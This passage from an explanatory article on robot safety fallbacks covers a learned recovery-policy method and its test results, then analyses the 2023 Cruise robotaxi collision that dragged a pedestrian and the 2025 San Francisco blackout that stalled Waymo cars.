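where cᵢ is the predicted risk of failure i steps ahead and γ makes later failures count for less. If C exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.

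For each simulated task, the researchers trained the recovery policy on 120 scripted escapes from near-failures. The world model also needed examples of failure. The researchers produced these by adding random noise to the trained policy's actions, so they should resemble the failures the robot causes while learning. For the real robot, a person steered the arm into failures that seemed likely, so those examples depended on the person's judgement.

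Over a million steps of learning in simulation, the system had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than the same learning method without protection. The largest reduction on any task was 65.8%. The researchers then replaced one component at a time. One version used the critic from Recovery RL instead of the world model to predict failures. Another replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the world model to search for a safe action.

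| Failed episodes during learning | Full system | Recovery RL's critic | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck in a marked area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball in a marked area | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Object and vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The planner did worst with the rolling ball, where it had more than twice as many failures as the learned recovery policy. Recovery with an inverse model may also struggle when objects move fast if it depends on a learned forward model to check its proposals. On the vase task, the results varied so much between training runs that the differences could be due to chance.

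The real-robot tests used a Franka Panda arm, with 50 training episodes for each of three tasks. The arm pushed an object treated as fragile around a wall, kicked a ball across uneven turf, and pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving at random. The number of failing steps fell by 73.1% on average. Task scores after training were similar to or higher than those of the unprotected method, but the differences were smaller than the variation in the scores. The simulated tests counted failed episodes rather than failing steps, so the larger percentage on the real arm does not mean that the system worked better there.

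Li and colleagues measured failures and task reward, but not completion rate, time to safety or relapse. A robot that escapes danger once and carries on would therefore get the same failure count as one that stays close to danger. They also point out that many methods called "recovery" prevent failures. Their own system is one of these, since a person has to fetch the ball once it has left the marked area.

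### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show how fallbacks can fail outside a laboratory. There is no public evidence that either involved an inverse model.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which gives this sequence:

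| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The software registers a collision at the side of the car, not the front. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h. |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's motion. |
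| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop. |

The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision. After a side collision, its less severe response was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that track objects for collision detection detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and started the pull-over response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not identify this as a place to stop.

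Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out the manoeuvre its designers had prescribed for the state it estimated, but the estimate was wrong. An inverse model would not have helped, because it would have computed a way to the roadside from the same wrong state, and a forward model that left out the pedestrian would have predicted that this was safe.

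The wheel mismatch limited the harm by triggering the second stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this stop the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 m. The mismatch worked like the step in the recovery routine that compares the robot's actual movement with the predicted one, but it triggered the stop only about four seconds after the car had started to pull over. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again.

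Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby person, including anyone underneath it. It should also wait briefly for remote staff to look. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before losing her, so losing her should have been a reason to stay still. Testers could check for this failure by deleting a person from the robot's estimate of its surroundings at the moment of contact and seeing whether the robot moves.

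Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they stay where they are in similar cases (Krisher, Associated Press, 2023). Koopman suggests that the original design may have been a response to criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets, some in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed after hearing that they were in the way of emergency vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported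 that a Waymo representative later told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day, but the surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting too long for an answer. The early hours went fairly smoothly, but the trouble came as the power cut continued into the evening, according to testimony from Waymo's Chinmay Jain reported by The Voice of San Francisco.

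Each car followed a cautious rule that works well when few cars need it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 40 a minute between them. On an ordinary day each car asks once an hour, for a total of 10 requests a minute. In a power cut each moving car asks every ten minutes, so 600 moving cars would send 60 requests a minute. The queue would grow until only 400 cars were moving and 200 were standing still, each waiting about five minutes for an answer. A test with one car would not reveal the problem, because that car would get its answer in 30 seconds.

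Stationary cars can also make the queue worse by trapping others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency workers waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that removing disabled cars depends too much on first responders, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

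Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut. Cars can then cross dark intersections without asking for help, Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Jain also told the hearing that Waymo can add remote assistants when demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). These changes address the cause of this backlog, but a faulty map update or a failed phone network could also make many cars need help at once. Without a phone network, the extra assistants could not reach the cars.

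Operators can look for such failures by simulating the whole fleet. They could switch off every traffic light at once, then measure how many cars are in a fallback at the same time and how long the last one waits. They should also test what a car does if its request for help goes unanswered. Pulling over before asking for help would keep the road clear, but the Cruise car injured the pedestrian further by pulling over. The car therefore has to make sure first that nobody is in the way or underneath it.
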